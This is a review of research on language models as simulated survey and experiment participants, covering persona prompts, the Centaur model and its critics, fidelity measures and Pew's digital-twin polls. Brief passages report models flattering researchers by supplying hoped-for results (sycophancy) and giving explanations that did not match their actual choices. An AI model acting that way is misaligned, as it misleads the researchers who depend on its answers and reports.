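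In the same year, Argyle and colleagues simulated surveys by giving a model demographic facts, such as race, gender and party identification, and testing how well it predicted survey results, including how people voted. Their results suggested that such prompts let a model represent different parts of the population. Aher and colleagues thought surveys might be the easier case, because text on the internet strongly links politics to demography, whereas what people do sometimes contradicts what they say.

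### What to tell the model about the person

Researchers still use demographic facts most often. These make simulated participants more varied, but they can also steer the model towards the wrong kind of text. A prompt that mentions ethnicity, for example, may produce text about ethnicity, such as a blog post, instead of text like that written by people of that ethnicity. Anthis and colleagues also suspect that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to answer as the most typical member of the group.

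A researcher can use names, places and other indirect cues to suggest a group without stating it, but these cues can also suggest other things about the person. Americans tend to assume that someone with a name common among African Americans is poorer and more likely to have a criminal record, and a model may learn the same association from what people write. The researcher can weaken the effect by using many names and pairing them with other details in realistic proportions.

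A model has less to infer when the prompt includes a longer record of the person. Park and colleagues put the transcript of a one- to two-hour interview into each prompt, and researchers at Columbia University built digital twins from people's answers to long surveys. Anthis and colleagues suggest adding emails, messages and social media posts, which people did not write for researchers. If the interview is old, the prompt may also need recent news, because the transcript does not cover events the person has lived through since.

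Giving a model more facts about a person does not always improve its predictions about them. In the Psych-201 study, Binz and colleagues put up to six kinds of information before each transcript: age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnosis and questionnaire scores. The effect on predictions was close to zero, ranging from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations. It was no larger in developmental experiments, where age is known to matter. The transcripts also contained the participant's earlier responses, which may already have provided much of the information that an age or a diagnosis could add. A survey with one question gives the model no such history, so the finding may not apply there. A short list of facts is also a much weaker test of whether personal information helps than an interview would be.

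### Asking about people instead of playing them

The researcher in the health example could ask the model what percentage of British adults would choose each answer. This takes one prompt instead of 1,000 and can capture disagreement that separate role-plays might miss. But it produces no individual participants, so the researcher cannot see whether the people who distrust chatbots also distrust doctors. Anthis and colleagues report that Meister and colleagues compared three ways to get a distribution of answers from a model: reading the token probabilities, asking for a list of simulated answers, and asking for percentages. Asking for percentages worked best and reading the probabilities worst, but performance was low overall.

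Researchers can also ask the model for an expert forecast. Hewitt and colleagues told GPT-4 that it would predict how people respond to various messages, without telling it to be one of those people. This approach uses the assistant's training, whereas role-play has to work against it. Anthis and colleagues expect the advantage of forecasting to grow as developers do more instruction tuning. They also warn that a model might infer which result the researcher hopes for and supply it.

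To study a negotiation or the spread of a rumour, researchers need many simulated people who respond to one another. Each of the generative agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 acts on a growing store of memories. One agent's actions shape the situation that the next one faces, so an unrealistic response can spread through the group. Researchers must also decide which agents meet, in what order they act and how much they remember.

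The methods above leave the model's weights unchanged. So does steering, in which researchers alter the model's internal activity as it runs, for example by adding a pattern that corresponds to political conservatism. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on records of what people did.

### Centaur

The best-known model of this last kind is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They started from Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters and built a dataset called Psych-101, which contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments. They transcribed the experiments into text by hand, with one document for each participant's session containing the instructions followed by every trial and response. Many of the experiments are bandit tasks, in which people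 choose repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts. Others concern memory, gambles or planning several steps ahead.

The model learned by predicting the next token, but only its errors on human responses counted, so it learned to predict what people did and not how psychologists word instructions. Binz and colleagues kept Llama's own weights fixed and trained a small addition to them. Where a layer of the model multiplies its input X by a matrix of weights W, they added a correction, with α setting its size:

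Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

In a layer with 8,000 inputs and 8,000 outputs, W has 64 million weights. L₁ is 8,000 by 8 and L₂ is 8 by 8,000, so together they have 128,000 weights. Across the whole model, the added weights equaled 0.15% of the original parameters, and training took about five days on one graphics processor. Training took one pass through the data, because longer training led to overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones.

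For the main test, Binz and colleagues trained on 90% of the participants in each experiment and predicted the responses of the other 10%. The score was the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual response, which is the same penalty that developers use to train reward models. They compared Centaur with Llama and with 14 existing cognitive and statistical models, each specialised for certain tasks. They then tried experiments that differed from the training data in their cover story, their structure or their whole subject. Lower scores are better:

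| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, known experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story: magic carpets, not spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| New structure: three slot machines, not two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| New subject: logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | no comparison |

A score of 0.44 means that a model typically gave a probability of about 64% to what the person did, and 0.56 means about 57%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the known experiments. For the new experiments, the specialised models had to keep the settings that fitted the most similar experiment in Psych-101, and these worked poorly when a third machine was added.

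Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur by feeding its own choices back into the transcript in place of a person's. In the horizon task, a bandit task about how people explore, Centaur earned an average of 54.12 points, compared with 52.78 for people, and explored to a similar degree. People took longer to respond when Centaur's predictions were less certain, and Centaur's internal activity predicted brain scans of people doing a planning task better than Llama's did.

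### Does Centaur model the mind or only predict choices?

Binz and colleagues called Centaur a foundation model of human cognition, but critics soon questioned how much it used the tasks. People tend to repeat or alternate their choices, so past choices can help predict the next one even without knowledge of the task. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur outperformed the specialised models even when given no task. When they removed the history of choices from other tasks, it underperformed.

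*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) reports a harsher version of this test on the four tasks that Centaur predicts best. Liu and Ding deleted the instructions, deleted everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to always choose the letter J. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when they deleted or replaced the instructions, and on two when they left only the choices. They conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand instructions.

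Their results also show that Centaur predicted better with the original text in every case, so it must have used that text to some extent. The order to choose J is an ambiguous test, because the transcript then showed a participant disobeying it, and a good model of that participant should predict more disobedience. The comparison with specialised models also gives Centaur an advantage. Binz and colleagues fitted each specialised model with the same settings for everyone, whereas psychologists usually fit these models to each person. Centaur could adapt to each person by reading their earlier choices.

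Predicting a person's next choice is also easier than behaving like a person throughout an experiment. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a game in which players choose between two slot machines. One pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swap after 50 rounds. The rule "repeat the last choice" predicts a real player well on most rounds, because players seldom switch. But when the rule makes every choice, it stays with the same machine after the swap. When Centaur made every choice, it did the same in some runs. Llama predicted choices less accurately but switched in a more lifelike way. The paper's benchmark for this task came from a standard learning formula, not from human players, though earlier experiments show that people do switch several rounds after the odds change.

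Namazova and colleagues used human data for the horizon task, and their result is hard to reconcile with the original report. People explore more when they have six choices ahead of them than when they have one, but Centaur did not show this effect. Binz and colleagues had compared total points and a measure of exploration, while Namazova and colleagues plotted how often Centaur chose the better machine as the rounds went by. Different patterns of play can produce similar totals, so both sets of figures could be correct. Centaur also did poorly on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in its training data. Participants in this test have to work out an unstated rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes, and Centaur made many more errors than people do.

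Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues tested Centaur for human limits and found none. It could recall up to 256 digits, where people commonly manage about seven, and could be prompted to respond in 1 millisecond, according to Kritik Bakis's *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a repost of a *Science* news story. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues argue that even a model without these faults might teach psychologists nothing, because predicting behaviour does not explain it. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, since it proposes no mechanism for how people think.

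Binz and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They described turning Centaur into a theory as the next step, and gave an example of how Centaur could help. In one experiment, people chose between two products that four experts had rated. A language model generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more favourable ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie. Centaur correctly predicted some choices that this rule got wrong, and in all of them people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. Binz and colleagues therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the number of favourable ratings and the experts' reliability. The new formula fitted the choices as well as Centaur did, and a psychologist can read and dispute it.

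Centaur's developers have not directly answered the charge that it takes shortcuts. They had not replied to questions about a newer critical study by the time Live Science published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*. In the Psych-201 study by Binz and colleagues, however, fine-tuning improved Centaur's predictions by an average of 0.28 standard deviations on new tasks outside its training data, Psych-101. Memorising Psych-101 could not produce that gain, but learning how one human choice tends to follow another might. The gain is also weaker evidence against the charge if the new tasks resemble the old ones, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that evaluating a fine-tuned model requires examining its training data carefully.

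Some uses of Centaur do not depend on whether it models cognition. Namazova and colleagues compare it with AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structure of proteins without modelling how they fold. A simulated participant could likewise be useful without explaining how people think, provided it behaves like a person when it acts alone. The evidence for Centaur is weakest on this point, so researchers have better grounds for using it to predict a real participant's next response than for using it to replace the participant.

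### Successors in 2026

*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes smaller models trained on the same Psych-101 data. It notes that nobody has tested whether they can extrapolate to conditions with more extreme outcomes than any in the data. It also cites a warning that cheap simulated data could lead researchers to favour questions that such models handle well.

In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) train one language model, Chiron, on a broader set of tasks: estimating a person's psychological traits from their writing or answers, predicting their other answers, and reproducing the spread of answers in a population. Experimenters seldom publish data on individual participants, so for the population task Ye and colleagues train Chiron on virtual respondents, generated so that their answers match the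 averages, spreads and effects in published studies.

In Ye and colleagues' own tests, Chiron predicted individuals' answers with an average accuracy of 50%, compared with 39–42% for leading general-purpose models. Its average error in the size of experimental effects was 0.22 standard deviations, compared with 1.25 to 3.90 for the others. Much of that gap probably comes from how widely the simulated answers vary. Researchers calculate a standardised effect by dividing the difference between two groups by the spread within them, so a model whose simulated participants all answer alike will greatly exaggerate the effect. Matching published averages and spreads corrects this error, but it cannot teach the model anything the published figures omit, such as how one person's answers to different questions are related.

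## How closely simulated answers match those of real people

Fidelity is how closely simulated responses match those of the people they stand for. Researchers measure it in several ways, which can give different results. Suppose the researcher who asked about health chatbots turns the survey into an experiment where half the participants first read that doctors have checked the chatbot's answers. Among real people, 40% of those who did not read the message say they would trust the chatbot, compared with 44% of those who did. Among simulated participants, the figures are 52% and 60%. The simulated effect is in the right direction but twice as large as the real one, and the simulation overstates trust by 12 points in the first group and 16 in the second. The simulation could help the researcher decide whether to use the message, but not estimate how many people trust chatbots.

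### Direction and significance

The simplest check is whether the simulated experiment gives an effect in the same direction as the human one, and whether that effect is statistically significant, meaning larger than chance would usually produce. Cui and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this kind, on 156 experiments from psychology and management. Hullman and colleagues report that language models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. The models also gave significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant among people, depending on the model.

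The false positives could cancel out the value of the successes. If 50 out of 100 hypotheses were true, simulations using a model with both of those rates would give significant results for about 41 of the true hypotheses and 42 of the false ones, so a significant result would not help a researcher tell true hypotheses from false ones. This is a worst case, since the two maximum rates may belong to different models. Some effects that were not significant among people may also be real but too small for the original studies to detect.

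Significance also depends on the number of participants, which a researcher can increase very cheaply in a simulation. A trivial gap of 0.02 standard deviations between two groups is far from significant with 1,000 simulated participants in each group, but clearly significant with 100,000.

### The size of effects

Researchers can compare the sizes of predicted and real effects across many experiments, usually by their correlation. In a 2024 working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues did this for 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 476 effects and 105,165 participants in total. They gave GPT-4 a description of an imaginary participant, the text that real participants had read and the question they had answered, and GPT-4 estimated how the imaginary participant would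 respond. They then averaged the responses in each condition and took the difference between conditions as the predicted effect. The predicted and real effects had a correlation of 0.85, and the predictions were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters.

The revised version, *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* in July 2026 and covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. It reports that correlations stayed high for studies that nobody had published or posted by the end of GPT-4's training data, so GPT-4 could not have memorised their results. Correlations were lower on a second archive of 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that compare many treatments at once, but the model again did about as well as the pooled forecasts of experts.

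Predictions can correlate perfectly with real effects and still be the wrong size. If three messages raise support by 1, 2 and 3 points, and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is 1. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary on the *Nature* study that GPT-4's estimates were about twice the real effects. *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?*, an article in the German newspaper taz, reports that human forecasters exaggerate too. Combining the model's forecasts with people's gave better predictions than either alone, so the two must have made partly different mistakes.

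Cui and colleagues also found that models overestimated effects, but the correlation between predicted and real effects was only about 0.5. With the best possible rescaling, predictions with a correlation of 0.85 account for 72% of the variation between real effects, compared with 25% for a correlation of 0.5. The difference may come partly from the experiments, since participants in Hewitt and colleagues' archive read or saw something and answered survey questions, which is close to what a language model does. Correlation also tends to be higher when the real effects vary more, so figures from two archives are not strictly comparable even for the same model.

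Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanStudy-Bench*, propose two scores that avoid some of these problems. The first replaces the strict line between significant and non-significant results with a probability. From the human data they calculate the probability p that an effect exists, starting from even odds, and from the simulated data they calculate the same probability q. The score is the chance that both populations have the effect or both lack it:

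agreement = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

If p and q are both 0.9, the agreement is 0.82. If the human data are inconclusive and p is 0.5, the agreement is 0.5 whatever the simulation's result, so a model's score doesn't depend on whether it reproduces a chance result.

The second score is the concordance correlation, which multiplies the ordinary correlation by a penalty for getting the average or spread of the effects wrong. In the example of the three messages, the penalty lowers the score from 1 to 0.36.

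Liu and colleagues reconstructed 12 well-known studies with more than 6,000 trials and used 10 language models as participants. They tested each model with no persona, with a simple instruction to play a participant, with demographic facts, and with a rich life story. Agreement with the human results was limited and inconsistent. The choice of persona made a large difference, but adding detail did not steadily improve the match, and larger models were not reliably better. Descriptions of such well-known studies were probably in the models' training data, which makes the poor agreement more striking.

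### Matching individuals

Simulated participants can produce the right average effect even if none of them answers like any particular person. Researchers usually test a digital twin by calculating its individual accuracy, the share of a person's answers that the twin gets right. This figure can be high just because most people answer alike. If 80% of people say yes to a question, a program that always answers yes is 80% accurate.

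*IA já consegue prever o que você vai curtir nas redes*, an article in the Brazilian magazine Revista Bula, reports on a study in which researchers showed 56 imitation social media posts to 1,511 Serbian adults and had 27 language models predict whether each person would like, dislike, share, comment on or ignore each post. The models were right 70.7% of the time on average, whereas always predicting the most frequent responses would have been right about 79.3% of the time.

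The researchers then limited the task to likes and dislikes and calculated balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on liked posts with its accuracy on disliked ones. Always answering "like" scores 50% on this measure, and the best models scored about 65.5%. They may have done better only by identifying unpopular posts, not by predicting who would dislike them. More detailed participant profiles barely improved the predictions in the first test, which fits that explanation.

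Individual accuracy can also understate how well a simulation performs, because people do not always repeat their own answers. Park and colleagues (2024) allowed for this when they tested simulated participants built from interviews with just over 1,000 people. These people answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, twice, two weeks apart. The researchers divided each simulated participant's accuracy by the real person's consistency between the two sessions, which gave 85%, according to Hullman and colleagues. Toubia and colleagues at Columbia University obtained 88% with a similar measure on behavioural economics experiments.

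The 85% figure is the share of people's answers that the simulated participants matched, divided by the share that people themselves repeated when asked again. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the simulated participants would have matched 68%. Dividing by consistency also raises the score a program can get by always giving the most common answer. Suppose again that 80% of people say yes, and that 90% give the same answer two weeks later. A program that always answers yes then scores 0.80 / 0.90, or 89%, without using any information about individuals.

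This does not show that Park and colleagues' simulated participants know nothing about individuals, since many survey questions have several options and no dominant answer. It does show that readers need to know what the commonest answer would score on the same questions. A more informative measure would start from there:

gain = (accuracy − accuracy of the commonest answer) / (retest consistency − accuracy of the commonest answer)

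In the example, a digital twin that is right 85% of the time has a gain of 50%, because 85% is halfway between 80% and 90%. Its score on the usual measure is 94%.

Retest consistency is not a strict upper limit on accuracy either. A person who gives their usual answer 95% of the time will give matching answers in two sessions only about 90% of the time, because they may depart from it in either session. A twin that always gave the person's usual answer would match them 95% of the time, which is about 105% of their retest consistency.

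### Matching the spread of answers

A pollster needs to know what share of people would choose each answer, but not who would choose it. Researchers therefore compare the distribution of simulated answers with that of human answers. One common measure is the total variation distance, the smallest share of simulated answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match.

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, built the first large standard test of this ability by combining 20 datasets of multiple-choice questions. Some questions pose moral dilemmas, such as whether to divert a train so that it kills two people instead of five. Others are about personality, political attitudes, economic choices or facts. The participants came from more than 130 countries. Hu and colleagues compare a model's error with that of a crude guess that every option is equally popular:

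score = 100 × (1 − distance from model to people / distance from equal split to people)

A perfect match scores 100, and a model as far off as the crude guess scores 0. Suppose 60% of people choose A, 30% choose B and 10% choose C. A model that predicts 80%, 15% and 5% is 20 points off, while the crude guess of an equal split is about 27 points off, so the model scores 25. A model that predicts A for everyone scores −50, even though A is the most popular answer. The score can also fall sharply when people are nearly evenly divided, because the crude guess is then almost right and a modest error is large by comparison.

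Hu and colleagues tested 45 models. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, most scored below 20, and nine scored below 0. In the version presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, they call the best models' fidelity "meaningful but modest". Models had particular trouble simulating specific demographic groups, especially religious and ideological ones.

Within a family of models, each doubling in size added about the same number of points to the score. Hu and colleagues think further growth may produce highly accurate simulators. Letting a model reason for longer before answering made little difference. It raised the score of OpenAI's o4-mini from 28.2 to 29.5 but lowered that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 40.5 to 39.5.

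Hu and colleagues found that instruction tuning, a term they extend to later stages such as RLHF, improved predictions on questions where most people agreed and worsened them where people were divided. Their explanation is that tuning makes the model better at following the instruction to predict a group's answers, but also concentrates its predictions on fewer options.

For larger models, the benefit outweighed the harm. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters scored 13 as a base model and 28 after instruction tuning. Binz and colleagues found that base models predict people better, but they measured the probability that a model gave to each participant's next response. Hu and colleagues instead asked the instruction-tuned models to state percentages for a whole group, and read the base models' predictions from their token probabilities. Instruction tuning can therefore make a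 model better at describing a group but worse at predicting one person's next response.

### Repeating real polls with digital twins

*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), by the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, describes one of the most thorough tests of simulated survey answers. Pew's researchers repeated three surveys from January to April 2026 with a digital twin of each participant they included. The surveys used a panel of randomly selected US adults, and the three simulations had 6,700, 3,398 and 4,981 twins.

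Each twin ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its prompt included the person's age, education, income, religion, voting record and other standard facts, and 71 answers from an earlier survey of their political attitudes. It also included observations about the person that a second model had written in the role of a social scientist. The twin answered one question at a time, in the same order and language as its human counterpart, and its earlier answers stayed in the prompt.

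Across nearly 300 questions, the simulated percentages differed from the real ones by an average of 12 points, and on about 28% of questions the average difference was more than 15 points. The average error was 11.3 points for the January survey, 14.7 for March and 11.2 for April. The Pew Research Center team had used the January survey to choose their settings, which might have made its results look better than the others, but its error was almost the same as April's.

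The error was 16.1 points for Republicans and 13.6 for Democrats, in both cases including people who lean towards the party. It was 12.5 for white adults, 13.5 for Asian adults, 13.9 for Hispanic adults and 15.1 for Black adults. Some of the largest errors were on current events:

| Question | US adults | Digital twins |
|---|---|---|
| Approve of Donald Trump's performance as president, January | 37% | 46% |
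| The same question, April | 34% | 46% |
| Approve of US military strikes against Iran | 36% | 48% |
| Think immigration officers may cover their faces at work | 38% | 17% |
| Have heard a lot about data centres | 25% | 3% |

The twins' approval of Trump stayed at 46% while real approval fell by three points. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) explains that most of the fall since his return to office was among Republicans, and that the twins did not reproduce it. In April, 88% of Republican twins approved, compared with 69% of real Republicans. On the strikes against Iran, the twins matched Democrats' approval at 9% but put Republican approval at 93% instead of 67%. The gap between the parties was therefore 84 points in the simulation and 58 in reality. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) says that the twins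 generally tend to exaggerate differences between groups.

A simulation can match the overall balance of opinion but get the share of people choosing each answer wrong. In Pew's question on abortion, 60% of real adults and 62% of twins wanted it to be legal in all or most cases. But 23% of adults chose "legal in all cases", compared with 13% of twins, and 11% of adults chose "illegal in all cases", compared with none of the twins. The average error across the four answers was 10.5 percentage points. By Hu and colleagues' formula, the twins would score about −35 on this question, worse than a guess that Americans split evenly between the four options.

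Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) found that 47% of the questions had at least one option that no twin chose, while at least one real participant chose each option on every question. This also happened with questions about everyday life. No twin reported sleeping four hours or less, or ten or more, and 69% reported sleeping five or six, compared with 39% of real adults.

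The choice of model affected the kind of error as well as its size. On a subset of questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 described a public with more extreme opinions than people hold, while Opus 4.6 described a more moderate one. Pew Research Center's *Different models get different questions correct* lists the questions from the January survey on which at least one model had an average error of 5 points or less. The list includes Trump's approval and face coverings. Opus 4.6 had a larger error on both, so GPT-5.1 must have come close. A researcher without human data would not have known which model to trust on which question.

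These results apply only to digital twins. Pew's researchers accept that asking a model for a group's percentages is generally more accurate, but they used twins to see which people and questions the model got wrong.

### Why the findings can all be true

GPT-4 predicted the results of experiments well while Opus 4.6 did badly at polling, because an experiment measures a difference. If a model overstates support by 12 points in both conditions, the error disappears when the researcher subtracts one from the other. A poll measures the level of support, so the whole error remains. The same group can also be easy to predict in experiments but hard to predict in polls. Bickley reports that Ashokkumar and colleagues predicted effects somewhat better for white and Republican samples. Pew's twins, however, had larger errors for Republicans than for Democrats.

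Simulated answers that match individuals more often can match the population less well. Suppose 60% of people say yes and the model has no information about which ones. If every twin says yes, 60% of the twins match their counterparts, but the simulated poll is 40 points too high. If each twin says yes with a probability of 60%, the poll is right, but only 52% of the twins match. High individual accuracy, like that of Park and colleagues' simulated participants, therefore does not guarantee an accurate poll. To improve on both measures at once, a model has to learn what distinguishes the people who say yes.

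Novelty explains some of the failures, but not most. Opinion on a war that began in February 2026 was hard to predict from older text, and the twins' answers about Trump resembled those that Americans gave early in his second term. But more than 120 of Pew Research Center's questions had appeared in earlier surveys, and the average error on those was also 12 points, regardless of how much opinion had changed. GPT-4 predicted unpublished experiments about as well as published ones, but an unpublished experiment can still involve a familiar kind of persuasion, so this success does not imply that models can predict responses to new events.

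The studies also tested models from different periods. Hewitt and colleagues used GPT-4, *SimBench* reports its best result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Pew tested models available in early 2026. Newer models may simulate people better, but this is harder to prove. In Stanford's *Social science researchers use AI to simulate human subjects*, Hewitt explains that newer models have more of the published studies in their training data, and that some can search the web for results. To test them as cleanly as GPT-4, researchers may need an archive of experiments that have never been put online.

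## Why simulated participants differ from people

Simulated answers go wrong for several reasons, and fixing one problem can make another worse. Knowing the cause of an error also helps a researcher judge whether it will recur on a new question.

### Too little variation

In a game that Arad and Rubinstein (2012) introduced in *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20. Both receive what they ask for, and a player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other receives 20 more. Asking for 20 guarantees 20 shekels but can never win the bonus, because nobody can ask for 21. Asking for 19 wins the bonus if the other player asks for 20. If p is the probability of that,

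expected payoff from 19 = 19 + 20 × p

Asking for 19 pays more on average than asking for 20 if there is more than a 5% chance that the other player will ask for 20. A player who expects the other to work this out and ask for 19 should ask for 18, and one who expects the other to ask for 18 should ask for 17.

Arad and Rubinstein gave the game to 108 economics students in Tel Aviv who had not studied game theory. The last column below follows from the students' choices:

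| Request | Share of students | Average payoff against these students |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6% | 20.0 |
| 19 | 12% | 20.2 |
| 18 | 30% | 20.4 |
| 17 | 32% | 23.0 |
| 16 | 6% | 22.4 |
| 11 to 15 | 14% | 16.2 or less |

In early 2024, Gao, Burtch and colleagues ran the game 1,000 times with each of eight language models (*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*). GPT-3.5's requests varied more than the students' did, but the advanced models nearly always asked for 19 or 20. Using those models in place of students would mislead a researcher who wanted to know the best request. Asking for 19 earns 29 shekels on average against players who split evenly between 19 and 20, but only 20.2 against the students, against whom the best request is 17.

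Answers from 1,000 people vary because people differ in experience, knowledge and mood. If one model is asked 1,000 times, its answers vary only because of differences in the prompts or the random choice of tokens. RLHF can narrow the range further. Suppose 60% of raters prefer cautious advice and 40% prefer bold advice. A model that always gives cautious advice earns a higher average reward than one that gives it 60% of the time, so training favours consistent caution.

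Gao and colleagues recruited 143 Americans to play this game and gave the models the players' age, income, religion and other demographic facts. These persona prompts did not make the models' requests more varied.

### The Columbia digital twins

A digital twin is built from much more information than a demographic profile contains. Peng, Gui and colleagues tested how much this helps in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025; published in *Science Advances* in 2026). They used the same panel of Americans as Toubia and colleagues' earlier twins. Each member had spent almost two and a half hours answering more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. Peng and colleagues ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of these people, on subjects such as online privacy, hiring algorithms and the sharing of misinformation. They put each person's full record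 into a prompt for GPT-4.1 and asked the resulting twin the same new questions. They had chosen the 164 outcomes to compare before collecting the data.

They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the answer scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.833. They also calculated the correlation between twins' and people's answers for each outcome, which shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins that did too.

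| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model: random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The full record, including those facts | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full record made the twins no more accurate than the 14 demographic facts did, since the difference of 0.002 is well within chance, but it did improve the correlation. Both results are possible because twins can rank people more correctly without getting closer to each person's answers. Suppose two people with similar demographics answer 2 and 4. If their twins both answer 3, each is wrong by 1 point. If the twins answer 3 and 5, each is still wrong by 1 point, but they put the two people in the right order.

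A correlation of 0.197 is still weak, and means the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variation between people. The twins' average answers were also off by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues roughly estimate is about as accurate as asking ten people.

But the language model is only part of the reason the correlation is weak. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional machine-learning model on the same personal records, together with real answers to the new questions from up to 650 people. The correlation between its predictions and the remaining people's answers stayed below 0.29. Either people's answers to new questions are hard to predict, or 500 questions of this kind do not capture what matters for predicting them. The digital twins, which had seen no real answers to the new questions, did as well on this measure as the conventional model did when trained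 on answers from about 180 people.

Peng and colleagues describe five distortions in the twins' answers: too little difference between twins, reliance on stereotypes, lower accuracy for some groups, ideological bias and excessive rationality. The evidence for the first is strong. Twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the answers the model gave with no personal information than to those of their human counterparts, with average distances of 0.175 and 0.252 of the scale. This narrow spread makes the twins a poor substitute for a population, though it does not necessarily make predictions about individuals worse.

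### Stereotypes and unequal accuracy

Much of a model's training text about a group may come from outsiders, and may describe what they think is typical of the group. Peng and colleagues cite earlier work, including a 2025 paper by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, that found models give stereotypical answers when prompted to imitate a demographic group.

Peng and colleagues tested whether a long personal record fixes this problem. Twins with full records answered much like twins with only demographic facts, with an average distance of 0.132 between their answers. Peng and colleagues conclude that the full twins rely heavily on demographics. This is plausible, but the same model produced both sets of answers, so they would share its tendencies even if it ignored demographics. A more direct test is whether simulated groups differ more than real ones. Pew Research Center's simulated Republicans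 and Democrats differed more than real Republicans and Democrats did.

Removing stereotypes from a model can also make it less accurate. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a study that simulates corporate executives. Developers try to stop models from associating jobs with one sex, so a model might make half the executives women, but about 90% of Fortune 500 chief executives were men in 2024. For pharmacists, the stereotype of a mostly male profession was once accurate, but 60% of American pharmacists are now women. Researchers therefore need to know the real proportions, because neither a "biased" nor an "unbiased" model, in the everyday sense, will reliably match them.

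The Columbia twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views or moderate religious attendance. Peng and colleagues think the training data may represent these groups better. The result for moderates may have a simpler explanation, which is that twins tend to answer near the average and so will usually be closer to people who do the same. This explains the results for education and income less well, unless people with more education and higher incomes also give more typical answers.

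### Agreeable answers

Instruction tuning and RLHF can also make a model more agreeable than people are. Anthis and colleagues call the resulting error sycophancy, and suggest that it explains the results of an experiment by Xie and colleagues on trust between players. GPT-4 trusted the other player more than people do. It also complied when the prompt said it needed to trust the other player, an instruction that did not sway people in the same way.

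The Columbia twins had a similarly favourable view of others. They were more likely than their human counterparts to think that people are fair and trustworthy, and more willing to pay taxes to improve healthcare for everyone. Their responses correlated less with people's on questions where one answer is more socially acceptable. People also give socially acceptable answers, as Anthis and colleagues point out, so survey responses are an imperfect standard for judging how agreeable a simulation should be.

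Peng and colleagues include these opinions under ideological bias, along with a favourable view of technology. The twins accepted hiring by algorithm more readily than people did and found targeted advertising less intrusive. They also rated ideas as less creative when the ideas were labelled as human. A researcher who asks simulated participants whether they would trust a health chatbot therefore has reason to expect too much trust. The bias might come from the training text, RLHF or a company's standing instructions to its model, and the study cannot separate these causes.

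Gao and colleagues saw a possible effect of the same training in the money request game. When they asked Claude 3 Opus to explain its high requests, it cited fairness to the other player. But winning the bonus takes nothing from the other player, so fairness is a poor reason to avoid it. Fairness may also not be the real cause of the high requests, since they also found that models' explanations did not always match their choices.

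### Too rational, except in famous experiments

Developers train models on far more text than any participant has read, and train them to give correct answers. A persona prompt does not remove the knowledge they gain from this training. In the Columbia studies, digital twins were nearly perfect on questions with a correct answer, and were more likely than people to choose the answer a skilled reasoner would give.

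The twins also failed to reproduce some well-documented human biases. One was the attraction effect, in which adding an option that is clearly worse than A, but not clearly worse than B, leads more people to choose A. Another was the compromise effect, in which people favour an option because it lies between two extremes. A marketing researcher who used the twins to decide which products to display together would miss both effects.

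In the money request game, by contrast, most models reasoned less deeply than the students. The best request in that game depends on what the others ask for, so a player cannot work it out from the rules alone. Asking for 19 is best if the others ask for 20, and asking for 17 is best against the Tel Aviv students. A model with more knowledge than people can therefore still mispredict what they will do.

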